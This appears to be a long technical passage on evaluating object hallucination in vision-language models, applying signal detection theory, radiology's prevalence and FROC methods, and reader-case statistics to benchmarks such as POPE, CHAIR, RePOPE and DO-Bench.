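| InstructBLIP | random | 93.9% | 16.5% | 88.7% | 89.3% | 2.52 | −0.29 |
| InstructBLIP | adversarial | 93.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 78.5% | 1.64 | −0.68 |
| MiniGPT-4 | random | 82.7% | 27.0% | 77.8% | 78.9% | 1.55 | −0.16 |
| MiniGPT-4 | adversarial | 83.3% | 50.1% | 66.6% | 71.4% | 0.96 | −0.48 |
| LLaVA | random | 99.8% | 90.9% | 54.4% | 68.7% | 1.54 | −2.11 |
| LLaVA | adversarial | 99.9% | 98.3% | 50.8% | 67.0% | 0.88 | −2.57 |

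LLaVA scores far worse than MiniGPT-4 on accuracy and F1, but its $d'$ is about the same. It differs in being extremely ready to say yes. This may help explain why Li and colleagues found that LLaVA answered general questions about images better than MiniGPT-4 despite its lower POPE score, a result they suggest comes from differences in training data. The estimate of LLaVA's $d'$ is fragile, though, because it depends on three missed objects out of 1,500. With six misses, it would have been 1.3 instead of 1.5.

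InstructBLIP's $c$ also seems lower on the adversarial questions than on the random ones, which suggests the model became more willing to say yes. But its hit rate barely changed, so a simpler reading is that the criterion stayed the same and the model had more evidence for the absent objects in the adversarial questions. That evidence moved the curve for absent objects to the right, which also moved the midpoint from which $c$ is measured.

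A fourth model, MultiModal-GPT, answered yes to every adversarial question and scored an F1 of 66.7%, although its answers contained no information about the images. This result also weakens Li and colleagues' evidence that POPE is stable under rewording. They asked LLaVA the question in four ways and got F1 scores between 66.7% and 68.7%, a much narrower spread than an older measure gave for LLaVA's captions. But a model that says yes to nearly everything will score about 67% under any wording, so they should have tested a model with a weaker tendency to say yes. Their comparison of yes-or-no answers with captions is more convincing. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it had said were absent, and MiniGPT-4's captions mentioned only 5 of 1,445.

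*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures readiness differently, as the share of questions the model answers yes minus the share whose correct answer is yes. It also uses pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite answers and gives credit only when the model gets both right, so a model that always says yes scores zero. The subtraction is easy to understand, but the result depends on ability as well as the criterion. On the random questions, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both said yes about 5 percentage points too often, even though InstructBLIP's criterion was considerably more lenient, because its better discriminability offset most of the effect of that leniency.

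### Recent models and answers below chance

POPE is still in use. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an extended form with 27,000 questions about three image collections, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the original size of 500 images with six questions each. Leading models of early 2026 have been scored on a harder, related benchmark, *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its creators generated 124 scenes, each containing an out-of-place object, and removed a typical object from each. For each scene, they asked about the out-of-place object six times and the removed one four times. Most of the prompts included a sentence that contradicted the image with varying certainty, such as a user's claim to be certain that a plainly visible object was not there.

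Gemini 3 Flash answered 88.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 85.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 85.2%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, scored 37.7%, below the 60% it would have scored by always answering yes. The misleading sentences make this a test of resistance to the user as much as of sight, so these results are not equivalent to POPE scores. But they show how far the leading models had moved from the near-constant yes of 2023. Some newer open models have the opposite bias and say no too often. The counts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B imply a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of only 2%, which gives a $c$ of about +1.1.

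LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes more often about absent objects (62%) than about present ones (38%), which gives a $d'$ of −0.6. The value is probably negative because this test violates the theory's assumption that the model applies one criterion to all questions. The misleading text pushes the model towards "no" when the object is present and towards "yes" when it is absent, so the criterion differs between the two groups of questions.

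In other tests, the evidence a model uses seems to favour the wrong answer. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, showed 18 open models pairs of photographs of zebras, leopards, whale sharks and other animals and asked whether both showed the same individual. In the hardest pairs, different animals looked alike in pose, light and background, while photographs of the same animal looked as different as possible. On these pairs, split equally between same and different animals, 17 of the models scored below 50%, so their $d'$ was negative. They presumably judged overall similarity instead of the stripes or spots that identify an animal. A stricter criterion would not fix this, because the models would still say yes more often to pairs that show different animals.

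Rayeed and colleagues report $d'$ and $c$ alongside accuracy because a model that always answers yes also scores 50%. They first apply a small correction, since $z$ is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each total number of questions. With this correction, MultiModal-GPT's answers to the adversarial POPE questions correctly get a $d'$ of zero.

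### How rarity changes human readers

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rarely there. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005. Their participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when targets appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with driving hazards, luggage scans and skin lesions.

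One explanation for missing rare targets is that people get used to saying no and start to answer too fast. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) supports this for some tasks: participants answered quickly when targets were rare, and they missed fewer when they could correct a response. But haste can't fully explain the effect of target frequency. An abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) describes a simulated luggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. Participants made more false alarms than usual, though they did not rush their yes answers. This suggests that the criterion for saying yes loosens when targets are common and tightens when they are rare.

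Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that making targets rare typically lowers both hits and false alarms, and attributes this to a stricter criterion and a tendency to stop searching earlier. Stopping early can also lower discriminability, because the person has gathered less evidence. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, which is another reason a person might gather less evidence.

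Radiologists want to know whether tests with many cancers can predict performance in screening, where cancers are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Fourteen radiologists read them, believing they were real cases. Six of them later read all 100 in one session, knowing it was a study.

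The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. They also recalled fewer healthy women in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference was not statistically significant. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found in the session by at least one of the six radiologists, and seven were found by all six. The cancers were therefore visible, and poor images can't explain the misses.

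In a laboratory study published in 2003, David Gur and colleagues varied the share of abnormal cases and found no change in the area under the ROC curve. The grant description on Grantome gives a planned range from about 33% down to 2%. Their result need not contradict Evans and colleagues, because the area stays the same when readers only change their criterion. Evans and colleagues cite a later analysis of the same data in which confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues told 22 radiologists to expect different numbers of abnormal X-rays in the same set of 30. The ROC results stayed the same, but the radiologists' eye movements and reading times changed.

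*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) is harder to reconcile with the finding by Evans and colleagues of more misses in the clinic. Nine radiologists reread, in a laboratory, screening mammograms they had read in the clinic. They had performed significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from each other.

Both studies changed more than prevalence, because a laboratory also lacks real patients, other cases in the queue and consequences for an error. The choice of cases may also have favored the clinic in the 2008 study, if cancers caught at the first reading were more likely to become known and so to enter the test set. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting cancers they already knew about. But their clinic results came from 14 radiologists who each saw about eight of the cases, so they could not compare every reader's own performance in the clinic and the laboratory.

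Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found reasonable agreement between test sets and clinical reading for groups of radiologists, provided that the readers also had each woman's earlier images. The evidence that people are stricter about saying yes when targets are rare is stronger than the evidence for any general rule about whether laboratory tests overestimate or underestimate readers' performance.

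### When the curves differ in width

The formula for $d'$ assumes that the evidence varies as much when a thing is present as when it is absent, which is often doubtful. Normal lungs look much alike, but nodules range from obvious to nearly invisible, so the curve for lungs with nodules may be wider. Photographs of forks probably vary in the same way.

The consequence is that $d'$ changes with the criterion even if the reader's ability doesn't. If one plots $z(H)$ against $z(F)$, the ROC curve becomes a straight line, whose slope is the width of the absent curve divided by that of the present curve. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and

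$$z(H) = 1.2 + 0.6\,z(F).$$

With 20% false alarms, this reader gets 76% hits, and the formula gives a $d'$ of 1.5. With a stricter criterion and 1% false alarms, it gets 42% hits and a $d'$ of 2.1, even though its ability to see hasn't changed.

Kundel (2000), in *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability*, proposed this explanation for why $d'$ was lower when cancer was more common in 12 studies of lung cancer on chest X-rays. $d'$ was as high as 3.9 when cancers were rare (0.9 in 1,000) and as low as 1.4 when they were common (476 in 1,000). Radiologists who screen healthy people need a strict criterion to avoid too many false alarms, and a stricter criterion raises $d'$ on a curve with a slope of about 0.6. But the slope can account for only part of the 2.5 drop, because even a change from 30% to 0.1% false alarms would shift $d'$ by about 1.0 on such a curve. Differences in the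 patients, the readers or the way the studies established who had cancer must have contributed.

The mammogram results also count against a simple version of this explanation. Evans and colleagues' error rates give a $d'$ of about 1.4 in the clinic, where cancer was rare, and 1.8 in the session. The difference could be due to chance, since there were 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, or the readers in the clinic may have searched less thoroughly.

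The tie between models A and B also depends on equal widths. If both had a slope of 0.6, A would be the better model: at B's false-alarm rate of 10%, it would find 85% of the objects, compared with B's 80%. Estimating the slope requires confidence ratings or token probabilities, which supply several points on the line, because a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates supplies only one. Without such data, a small difference in $d'$ between models with very different criteria, such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, is not worth interpreting.

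### From a half-yes benchmark to use

If a share $p$ of the things a user asks about are present, the share of yes answers that are right is

$$\frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}.$$

A benchmark in which half of the objects asked about are present can supply $H$ and $F$ for this formula. Its accuracy, F1 and published share of correct yes answers don't apply at other values of $p$, because they were calculated with $p$ at one half. On the random POPE questions, 85% of InstructBLIP's yes answers were right. If 5% of the objects were present and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 23% would be right. On the adversarial questions, the share would fall from 68% to 10%.

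The calculation assumes that $H$ and $F$ stay the same when the objects asked about become rare. This is usually false for people, but it is more plausible for a model that gets each question in a new conversation, because it has no record of how often the previous answers were no. It won't become careless after a thousand photographs without a fork, but it also won't become suitably stricter about saying yes unless someone tells it that forks are rare or moves its cut-off.

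Telling a model how common something is may not have the right effect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI and stated how common each kind was. If the stated share of one kind drops from 50% to 5%, an ideal reader lowers its log-odds for that kind by $\ln 19$, or about 2.9, on every text. The base models, which had only learned to continue text, adjusted too little, and most of the versions trained as assistants adjusted too much. The texts contained no images, so vision-language models may react differently, but a developer who writes "most of these parts are intact" into a prompt should check how this changes the hit rate. Moving the cut-off on the token probabilities has a more predictable effect. Some training and decoding methods that seem to reduce hallucination may do little more than move this cut-off.

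The larger obstacle is the choice of absent objects, which correcting for prevalence cannot fix. InstructBLIP's false-alarm rate was 16% when absent objects were chosen at random and 45% when they were chosen adversarially. Real questions follow neither rule. A blind person asks about a fork because there is a plate, or about a step because there is a door, which resembles the adversarial choice. An inventory program that checks for a fixed list of 80 objects comes closer to the random one.

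A test of POPE's size, in which half the correct answers are yes, is also too imprecise for rare objects. Suppose a model says yes to 90% of present objects and to 15 of 1,500 absent ones, a false-yes rate of 1%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.6%. If one object in a hundred is present, between 36% and 60% of the model's yes answers would then be right. A test for rare objects needs many more absent objects than present ones, and its questions should be ones that the model's users ask.

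## Scoring free descriptions against what is in the image

Yes-or-no questions test every model on the same list of objects, but free descriptions vary in what they mention, so one model may make three claims about a photograph and another thirty. Descriptions also leave out most absent objects, so there are no correct "no" answers to count and a false-alarm rate can't be calculated. A claim can also name an object that is in the image but give the wrong location. The standard score for descriptions handles these problems poorly.

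### How a model can gain by saying less

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced that score, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{fabricated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a fabricated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

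A program searches each caption for the 80 kinds of object labeled in MS-COCO. It uses a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person, and it does not count "hot dog" as a dog. An object counts as present if it has a label or if a human caption for the photograph mentions it. The researchers needed both sources because, for example, COCO labels only dining tables, while people also write "table" for a coffee table.

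"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" proposes a separate measure of fabrication because the usual scores, which compare a caption with human ones, can rise while fabrication gets worse. Training a model called TopDown to maximize one such score, CIDEr, raised it from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of captions with a fabricated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Across all the models on the main test set, that share ranged from 7.4% to 17.7%. One caption added a fork to a plate of broccoli. A language model that saw only the preceding words ranked "fork" first, while a classifier that saw only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

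Captions in 2018 were about a sentence long. The test in *Not Blind but Silenced* asks for a detailed description and allows 512 tokens, which gives a model many more chances to make a false mention. If 5% of mentions are false and the errors are independent, 14% of captions with three mentions will contain at least one false mention, as will 46% of captions with twelve. A $\text{CHAIR}_s$ figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the captions.

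$\text{CHAIR}_i$ divides by the number of mentions, but a model can still improve its score by mentioning fewer objects. Suppose a photograph contains ten labelled objects, and a model mentions eight objects, six of which are in the photograph. Its developer then makes it stop after four mentions, all of them correct.

| | Full caption | Trimmed caption |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects mentioned | 6 | 4 |
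| Fabricated objects | 2 | 0 |
| $\text{CHAIR}_i$ | 25% | 0% |
| Coverage (share of the ten objects mentioned) | 60% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The fabrication score is now perfect, although the model's perception has not improved. Gains like this are easy to get because fabricated objects tend to appear late in a caption, so a shorter length limit removes them first.

F1 favours the full caption only because its formula fixes how many omissions are as bad as one fabrication, and users weigh those errors differently. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people in which some preferred captions that cover more and others preferred captions that are more often correct. A developer who serves both groups needs to know which combinations of coverage and fabrication a model can reach.

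### Marks on an X-ray

A scan may contain several lesions or none, and the radiologist decides how many findings to report. In an ordinary ROC study, the radiologist gives each image a single rating, which can be scored as correct for the wrong reason. If the radiologist overlooks a cancer but suspects healthy tissue elsewhere on the same image, the high rating still counts as a success.

In the online textbook chapter *The FROC paradigm*, Dev Chakraborty traces the "free-response" method to a 1961 hearing experiment in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a tone in noise, without knowing how many tones there would be. Philip Bunch and colleagues brought the method to radiology in the late 1970s. They drilled 10 to 20 small holes in each of several Teflon sheets, put a block of plastic on top to make the holes harder to see, and X-rayed them. The observers knew only that a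 sheet could have from 0 to 30 holes. They marked each suspected hole and rated it from 1 (least likely a hole) to 4 (most likely). A mark within about a millimetre of a hole counted as correct.

For any cut-off $t$ on the ratings, the results give two numbers:

$$\text{lesions found} = \frac{\text{correct marks rated } t \text{ or higher}}{\text{all lesions}}, \qquad \text{false marks per image} = \frac{\text{false marks rated } t \text{ or higher}}{\text{all images}}.$$

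Lowering the confidence cut-off adds both correct and false marks. The free-response curve, or FROC curve, plots the fraction of targets correctly marked against the average number of false marks per image at every cut-off. It ends where the reader has nothing further to mark, and its horizontal axis has no fixed limit because an image can have any number of false marks.

This makes the area under the curve useless as a score. A perfect reader finds every lesion and makes no false marks, so the curve is a vertical line with no area under it. *Empirical plots from FROC data*, another chapter of the textbook, advises against ever using this area to measure performance.

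Chakraborty's later methods keep the vertical axis and replace the horizontal one with the share of normal images that have at least one false mark rated $t$ or higher. That share cannot exceed one. *Effect of reconstruction methods and x-ray tube current–time product on nodule detection* describes the area under this alternative curve (AFROC) for lung nodules as the probability that a nodule's rating is higher than every rating on a normal case. Unmarked lesions and unmarked normal images get the lowest possible rating, and ties count as half. In the weighted version, a patient with five nodules counts no more than a patient with one.

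Suppose a radiologist rates one lesion 3 and misses another. Of two normal images, one has false marks rated 1 and 2, and the other has none. The first lesion ranks above both normal images. The missed lesion ranks below the first normal image and ties with the second. The area is therefore $(1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625$.

Studies that use locations can also detect smaller differences, because readers no longer get credit for suspecting the wrong place. In an example from *investigation of methods for analyzing location specific observer* (2008), the chance of detecting a real difference was 41% with Chakraborty's method and 24% with an ordinary ROC analysis.

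### Putting a captioning model on the curve

Researchers already use these curves to score software that marks locations, such as the polyp detectors in *TRUE-Colon* (2026). The trimmed caption shows why they would also suit a model that writes descriptions. Suppose the model attaches a confidence to each of its eight mentions: 99%, 97%, 95%, 90%, 70% and 60% for the six real objects, and 80% and 50% for the two false ones. With a cut-off of 90%, it reports four real objects and no false ones. With a cut-off of 50%, it reports all six real objects and both false ones. The two captions are points on the same curve, so trimming moves the model along the curve without raising it. A model that saw better would report all six real objects with fewer than two false ones.

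To draw such a curve, researchers would need a confidence for every claim. They could use the probability of the token that names the object, though that also depends on the sentence around it, or they could ask the model to rate each claim afterwards. Getting a confidence was easy for the tuberculosis detector in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–based Automatic Detection Algorithm* because, unlike a description, its output included a probability for every pixel, and the highest one inside a lesion served as the confidence for that lesion.

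To score free descriptions, researchers would also need the locations of the objects the model reports. CHAIR gives credit for "a chair by the window" if there is a chair anywhere in the photograph, even if the model invented the one by the window. Asking the model for a point or a box would expose this error, provided that researchers decide how close it must be to the object. For round nodules, Chakraborty suggests accepting a mark within one diameter of the centre, but he warns against a rigid rule. Programs also tend to mark the same thing several times, so someone has to merge the duplicates. Captions can contain duplicates too, since "a man" and "the cyclist" may be the same person.

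Another difficulty is that everyday photographs have no equivalent of a normal scan, since nearly all of them contain some labelled object. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of abnormalities outside the bowel on CT scans, had very few normal cases in one analysis, so it used the false marks on all cases. Captioning researchers could do the same, but a caption can then score higher by mentioning fewer objects. In the full caption, the highest-rated fabrication has a confidence of 80%, and four of the ten real objects outrank it, which gives a score of 0.4. The trimmed caption has no fabrication, so its four mentioned objects each count as a win and the six unmentioned objects each count as a tie, worth half a win. Its score is $(4 + 3)/10 = 0.7$.

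A single score compares models fairly only if they all include claims down to a similar level of confidence. Researchers could ask each model for its normal description and for a long list of claims, including doubtful ones, each rated for confidence. They could then compare how many real objects the models find at the same rate of false claims, such as one for every two photographs. Each model's normal description would show how many real objects and false claims a user gets in practice.

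### What counts as a claim

Scoring claims requires first finding them in the text. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, published in October 2026, measures how often CHAIR goes wrong by treating every mention of an object as a claim that the object is present. The researchers collected 25,497 mentions from five open models' captions of COCO photographs. They distinguish four kinds of mention that don't claim the object is present: objects that appear only in a picture or logo ("a painting of a ship"), objects mentioned only to explain what something else is for ("a bridge for people to cross"), denials, and hedges ("possibly a remote control").

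Non-assertive mentions made up 1.3% of all mentions in captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and 4.2% to 5.0% in captions by four newer models. Meanwhile, the share of actual claims that were fabricated fell from 28.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to between 5.7% and 8.9% for the newer models. CHAIR wrongly counts about half of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations, so these errors grew from about 2% of the hallucinations it reports for LLaVA-1.5 to 28% to 37% for the newer models.

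The published rates allow a rough count for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Of 1,000 mentions, 50 don't assert that an object is present, and CHAIR counts about 25 of those as hallucinations. Of the other 950, about 63 name an object that isn't labeled in the photograph, and CHAIR counts about 43 of them. CHAIR's total of 68 is close to 63, but more than a third of the 68 shouldn't be counted, and 20 of the 63 are missing. Those 20 aren't necessarily mistakes, because CHAIR also accepts objects mentioned in the human captions, and some of those may be in the photograph. The new benchmark uses only COCO's object labels.

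Hedges create the most serious problem for honesty. If only a handle is visible, "possibly a fork" expresses the right amount of doubt, but CHAIR may well score it the same as "a fork" if the handle belongs to a spoon. A developer could therefore lower the score without reducing false claims by training the model to stop hedging and to leave out doubtful objects or deny them in other words. Whether a hedge counts as a weak claim or no claim is partly a matter of convention, so the researchers tested their detectors under both conventions. In both cases, the detectors flagged many of the mentions that still counted as non-assertive.

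### Language models as judges

A language model that reads the whole caption should do better than a program that searches for words. It can recognise when "orange" is a colour, whereas CHAIR mistook the colour for the fruit so often that Chen and colleagues removed the word from their main analysis. THRONE, a 2024 measure, prompts a language model to judge whether the caption implies that each object exists. It handled denials well, counting 0% to 14% of them as hallucinations compared with CHAIR's 30% to 68%. But it did worse than CHAIR on objects that appear only in pictures within the image, counting 58% to 66% of them as hallucinations depending on the model, and it also counted more than half of the hedged mentions. The wording of the prompt probably explains the errors on pictures, since "a poster of a horse" in some sense implies a horse.

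The new benchmark depends on a model judge. GPT-4o read each caption without the image and decided whether each mention was a claim. Two people independently labelled 250 mentions. They agreed with each other on 91.8% and with GPT-4o on 90.9%, so on average the judge was about as reliable as a second person. When people and GPT-4o agreed that a mention was not a claim, they also agreed on its type for 98.9% of denials but only 82.6% of hedges. The judge probably makes fewer errors on a typical caption, because most of the 250 mentions came from the difficult categories. An error rate of 9% would be alarming in ordinary captions, where only 6% to 9% of claims are fabrications.

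A judge that reads only text can identify what a caption claims, but it needs the labels to determine whether the claim is true.

### Errors in the labels

In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the labels in POPE, the yes-or-no benchmark built on 500 COCO photographs. Two people re-examined every photograph and agreed on a new answer to each question. Of the questions labeled yes, 9.3% named an object that wasn't there and another 13.8% were ambiguous. A scooter was labeled as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Of the questions labeled no, 1.7% named an object that was there and 4.3% were ambiguous. Most of those errors involved objects that were hard to see, such as people in the background or a strip of carrot in a salad.

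Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. On the random version of the test, the number of false yes answers almost doubled for most models. For Ovis2-8B it rose from 22 to 45, so about half of these errors had gone uncounted under the old labels.

The ranking by F1 also changed. The top ten models' original scores were within 1.3 points of each other, so small corrections could reorder them. The table shows results for two of the models, averaged over POPE's three versions. The last two columns, discriminability and criterion, are calculated from the published counts.

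| Model | Labels | Hits | False alarms | F1 | Rank | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | original | 93.5% | 14.4% | 90.1% | 1 | 2.57 | −0.23 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | corrected | 99.0% | 13.9% | 91.3% | 10 | 3.41 | −0.62 |
| Ovis2-4B | original | 86.3% | 5.7% | 89.9% | 3 | 2.67 | +0.24 |
| Ovis2-4B | corrected | 95.3% | 5.4% | 94.2% | 1 | 3.28 | −0.03 |

By $d'$, InternVL2.5-26B and Ovis2-4B separate present from absent objects about equally well under either set of labels, and the correction even puts InternVL2.5-26B slightly ahead. Its fall from first place to tenth therefore isn't good evidence that it sees less well than its original score suggested. The correction changed which response criterion scores better. Under the original labels, a model that correctly said there was no broccoli was given a miss, and this lowered Ovis2-4B's score more because it is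 less likely to say that an object is present. Its misses fell from 206 to 56 after the correction. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B's false alarms had more effect on the ranking.

Scoring descriptions involves a different mix of errors, because a model that describes a photograph in detail mentions small things that annotators may have skipped. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that most label errors in Pascal VOC, another widely used collection, are objects nobody annotated, many of them small. When a model mentions such an object, CHAIR counts it as a fabrication unless a human caption also mentions it, so a model that sees more can get a worse score. The share of wrong "no" labels in POPE, 1.7%, understates this risk for captions, because POPE's designers chose the absent objects by rule, whereas a model that sees well will mention unlabelled objects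 that are actually in the image.

### Images made to a known answer

Researchers can avoid some label errors by constructing the image themselves. For DO-Bench, published in April 2026, Wang and colleagues generated scenes with an out-of-place object and edited out a typical one, and five annotators checked every image. To check whether models were reacting to traces of the editing, they measured the visible traces and found no significant correlation with false "yes" answers in any of ten open models. They also repeated the test on a smaller set made from 50 real photographs and saw the same trends.

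DO-Bench separates a failure to see from a failure to resist misleading text. For each out-of-place object, the researchers cropped the image twice, once to the object's surroundings and once to the object itself, and asked a neutral question. "PerceptionAbility" is 100 minus the average percentage of wrong denials on these two crops. The second measure uses the full image and four prompts, a neutral one and three that contradict the image with growing certainty ("I suspect", "I believe", "I am certain"):

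$$\text{PriorRobust} = 100\left(1 - \frac{A + B}{2}\right),$$

where $A$ is the area under the curve of misses across the four prompts and $B$ the corresponding area for false alarms, both scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
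| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |

InstructBLIP-7B, a model from 2023, scores about as high as GPT-5.2 on PerceptionAbility but only 8.4 on PriorRobust. A model that always said yes would score 50 on PriorRobust, so the 8.4 means that InstructBLIP-7B mostly repeated whatever the prompt claimed. It is doubtful that it perceives as well as GPT-5.2, because every crop contains the object in question. PerceptionAbility is therefore a hit rate, and a model that always said yes would score 100. Asking about absent objects on the same crops would also give a false alarm rate, which is needed to tell perceptual ability from a tendency to say yes.

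### Reports scored against reports

For medical images, researchers compare the model's report with one a radiologist wrote, since they usually have no list of everything that is visible. Measures of word overlap are bad at this comparison because "no fluid around the lungs" and "fluid around the lungs" share almost all their words.

RadGraph F1 compares content instead. A program extracts the findings and body parts from both reports, together with the relations between them, such as which finding is in which lung. The score is the F1 for the overlap. GREEN uses a language model to list the findings on which the two reports agree and the clinically significant errors, which include false findings, missed findings and wrong locations or severity. Its formula is

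$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}.$$

Omissions count as errors, so trimming a caption no longer raises its score. If the ten objects in the earlier photograph were findings and every error were significant, the full caption would score $6/(6+2+4) = 0.5$ and the trimmed one $4/(4+0+6) = 0.4$. Like F1, the formula fixes the relative weight of omissions and fabrications, in this case counting them equally. A radiologist would rarely accept that weighting for both a missed cancer and a missed old rib fracture.

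Both measures follow radiologists' own counts of errors in pairs of reports more closely than BLEU, an older measure of word overlap, does. This is good evidence that they capture what radiologists consider a disagreement between two texts, but not that the reference text is right. If the radiologist who wrote the reference overlooked a nodule and the model reports it, both measures lower the model's score.

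### Readers and cases as samples

Even with perfect labels, a difference between two scores may arise by chance from the images used or the conditions under which the models answered. Radiology researchers had this problem when comparing scanners. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 cases with the disease, and 25 to 100 without it. Each radiologist usually reads every case with both scanners.

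Suppose the new scanner does better in the study. Its advantage might have been smaller with patients who had more tumours that the old scanner shows well, or with radiologists who gained less from the new images. If the analysis treats only the patients as a sample, its conclusion applies only to the radiologists in the study, and vice versa. A hospital deciding whether to buy the scanner needs a conclusion that applies to other patients and other radiologists, so the analysis has to treat both as samples.

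With $R$ readers and $C$ cases, the uncertainty of the average difference (its standard error, SE) is approximately

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{C},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is how much the difference between the scanners varies from reader to reader and $\sigma_C$ how much it varies from case to case. A third term, for quirks of one reader on one case, shrinks as either number grows. The formula shows that more patients can't make up for too few radiologists, because the first term stays the same however large $C$ becomes.

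These quantities are hard to estimate in practice when all the readers see the same cases, because their results are then correlated. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz (1992) recalculate each reader's ROC area with one patient left out at a time, which gives a separate value for every patient, and then apply an analysis of variance to those values. Obuchowski and Rockette (1995) analyze the areas themselves and model the correlations between them. Hillis and colleagues later unified the two methods, and *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software that uses both to calculate how many readers and cases a study needs.

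When a test has several questions about each image, the sample size for comparing models is the number of images, not the number of questions. DO-Bench has 1,240 questions but 124 scenes, and a scene that confuses a model on one question is likely to confuse it on the others. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 0.4 points apart in accuracy on that test, a difference of five or six questions, so the result doesn't show which is better.

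What plays the part of the readers depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw:

- Repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt measure the randomness in how it picks tokens. Wang and colleagues ran each closed model three times for this reason. With settings that always pick the likeliest token, the runs should be nearly identical and add almost nothing.
- Different prompts show whether a result holds for users who word their requests differently.
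- Different models, or several training runs of one model, show whether a training method works in general or only improved one particular copy.

Three runs with one prompt are like one radiologist reading the same X-rays three times, which doesn't show how a second radiologist would do. A developer who will use one model with one fixed prompt doesn't need that information and can treat only the images as a sample, as the tuberculosis study did with its cases when it analysed a single physician. But a paper that claims its method reduces hallucination in vision-language models makes a claim about prompts and models it didn't test.

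### Differences of one or two points

Wang and colleagues also reworded their misleading prompts, which makes it possible to see how much the wording matters. These are the PriorRobust scores of two models with three sets of templates:

| Templates | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65.7 | 61.6 | −4.1 |
| Second | 61.7 | 73.1 | +11.4 |
| Third | 56.4 | 66.4 | +10.0 |

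InternVL2.5-8B looks more robust with the first set, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B does with the other two. Wang and colleagues conclude that the measure is stable because the nine models they tested this way ranked similarly across the sets (rank correlations of 0.88 to 1.00). That is fair for the ranking as a whole, which includes models more than 50 points apart, but three wordings are too few to show which of these two models is more robust. Their average difference is 5.8 points, and if the three sets are a sample of possible wordings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −16 to +27.

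The choice of images adds uncertainty of its own. A typical CHAIR test, such as the one in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025), uses 500 random COCO photographs. Suppose a new method lowers the share of captions with a fabrication from 50% to 48%, and in 20% of the photographs only one of the two captions contains a fabrication. Because both versions describe the same photographs, only those 20% matter for the comparison, and the standard error is

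$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.02^2}{500}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval for the improvement runs from −2 to +6 points. The researchers would need 2,000 photographs to halve the standard error. Actual intervals are of a similar size. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* used 2,000 photographs per model and reports fabrication rates of 6.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (interval 5.7% to 7.5%) and 7.0% for InternVL3-8B (interval 6.2% to 7.8%). Those figures are no reason to prefer either model.

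Now suppose that the improvement also varies with the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the differences between photographs persist whatever the prompt. The formula for readers and cases gives these standard errors:

| Prompts | Photographs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 500 | 2.2 points |
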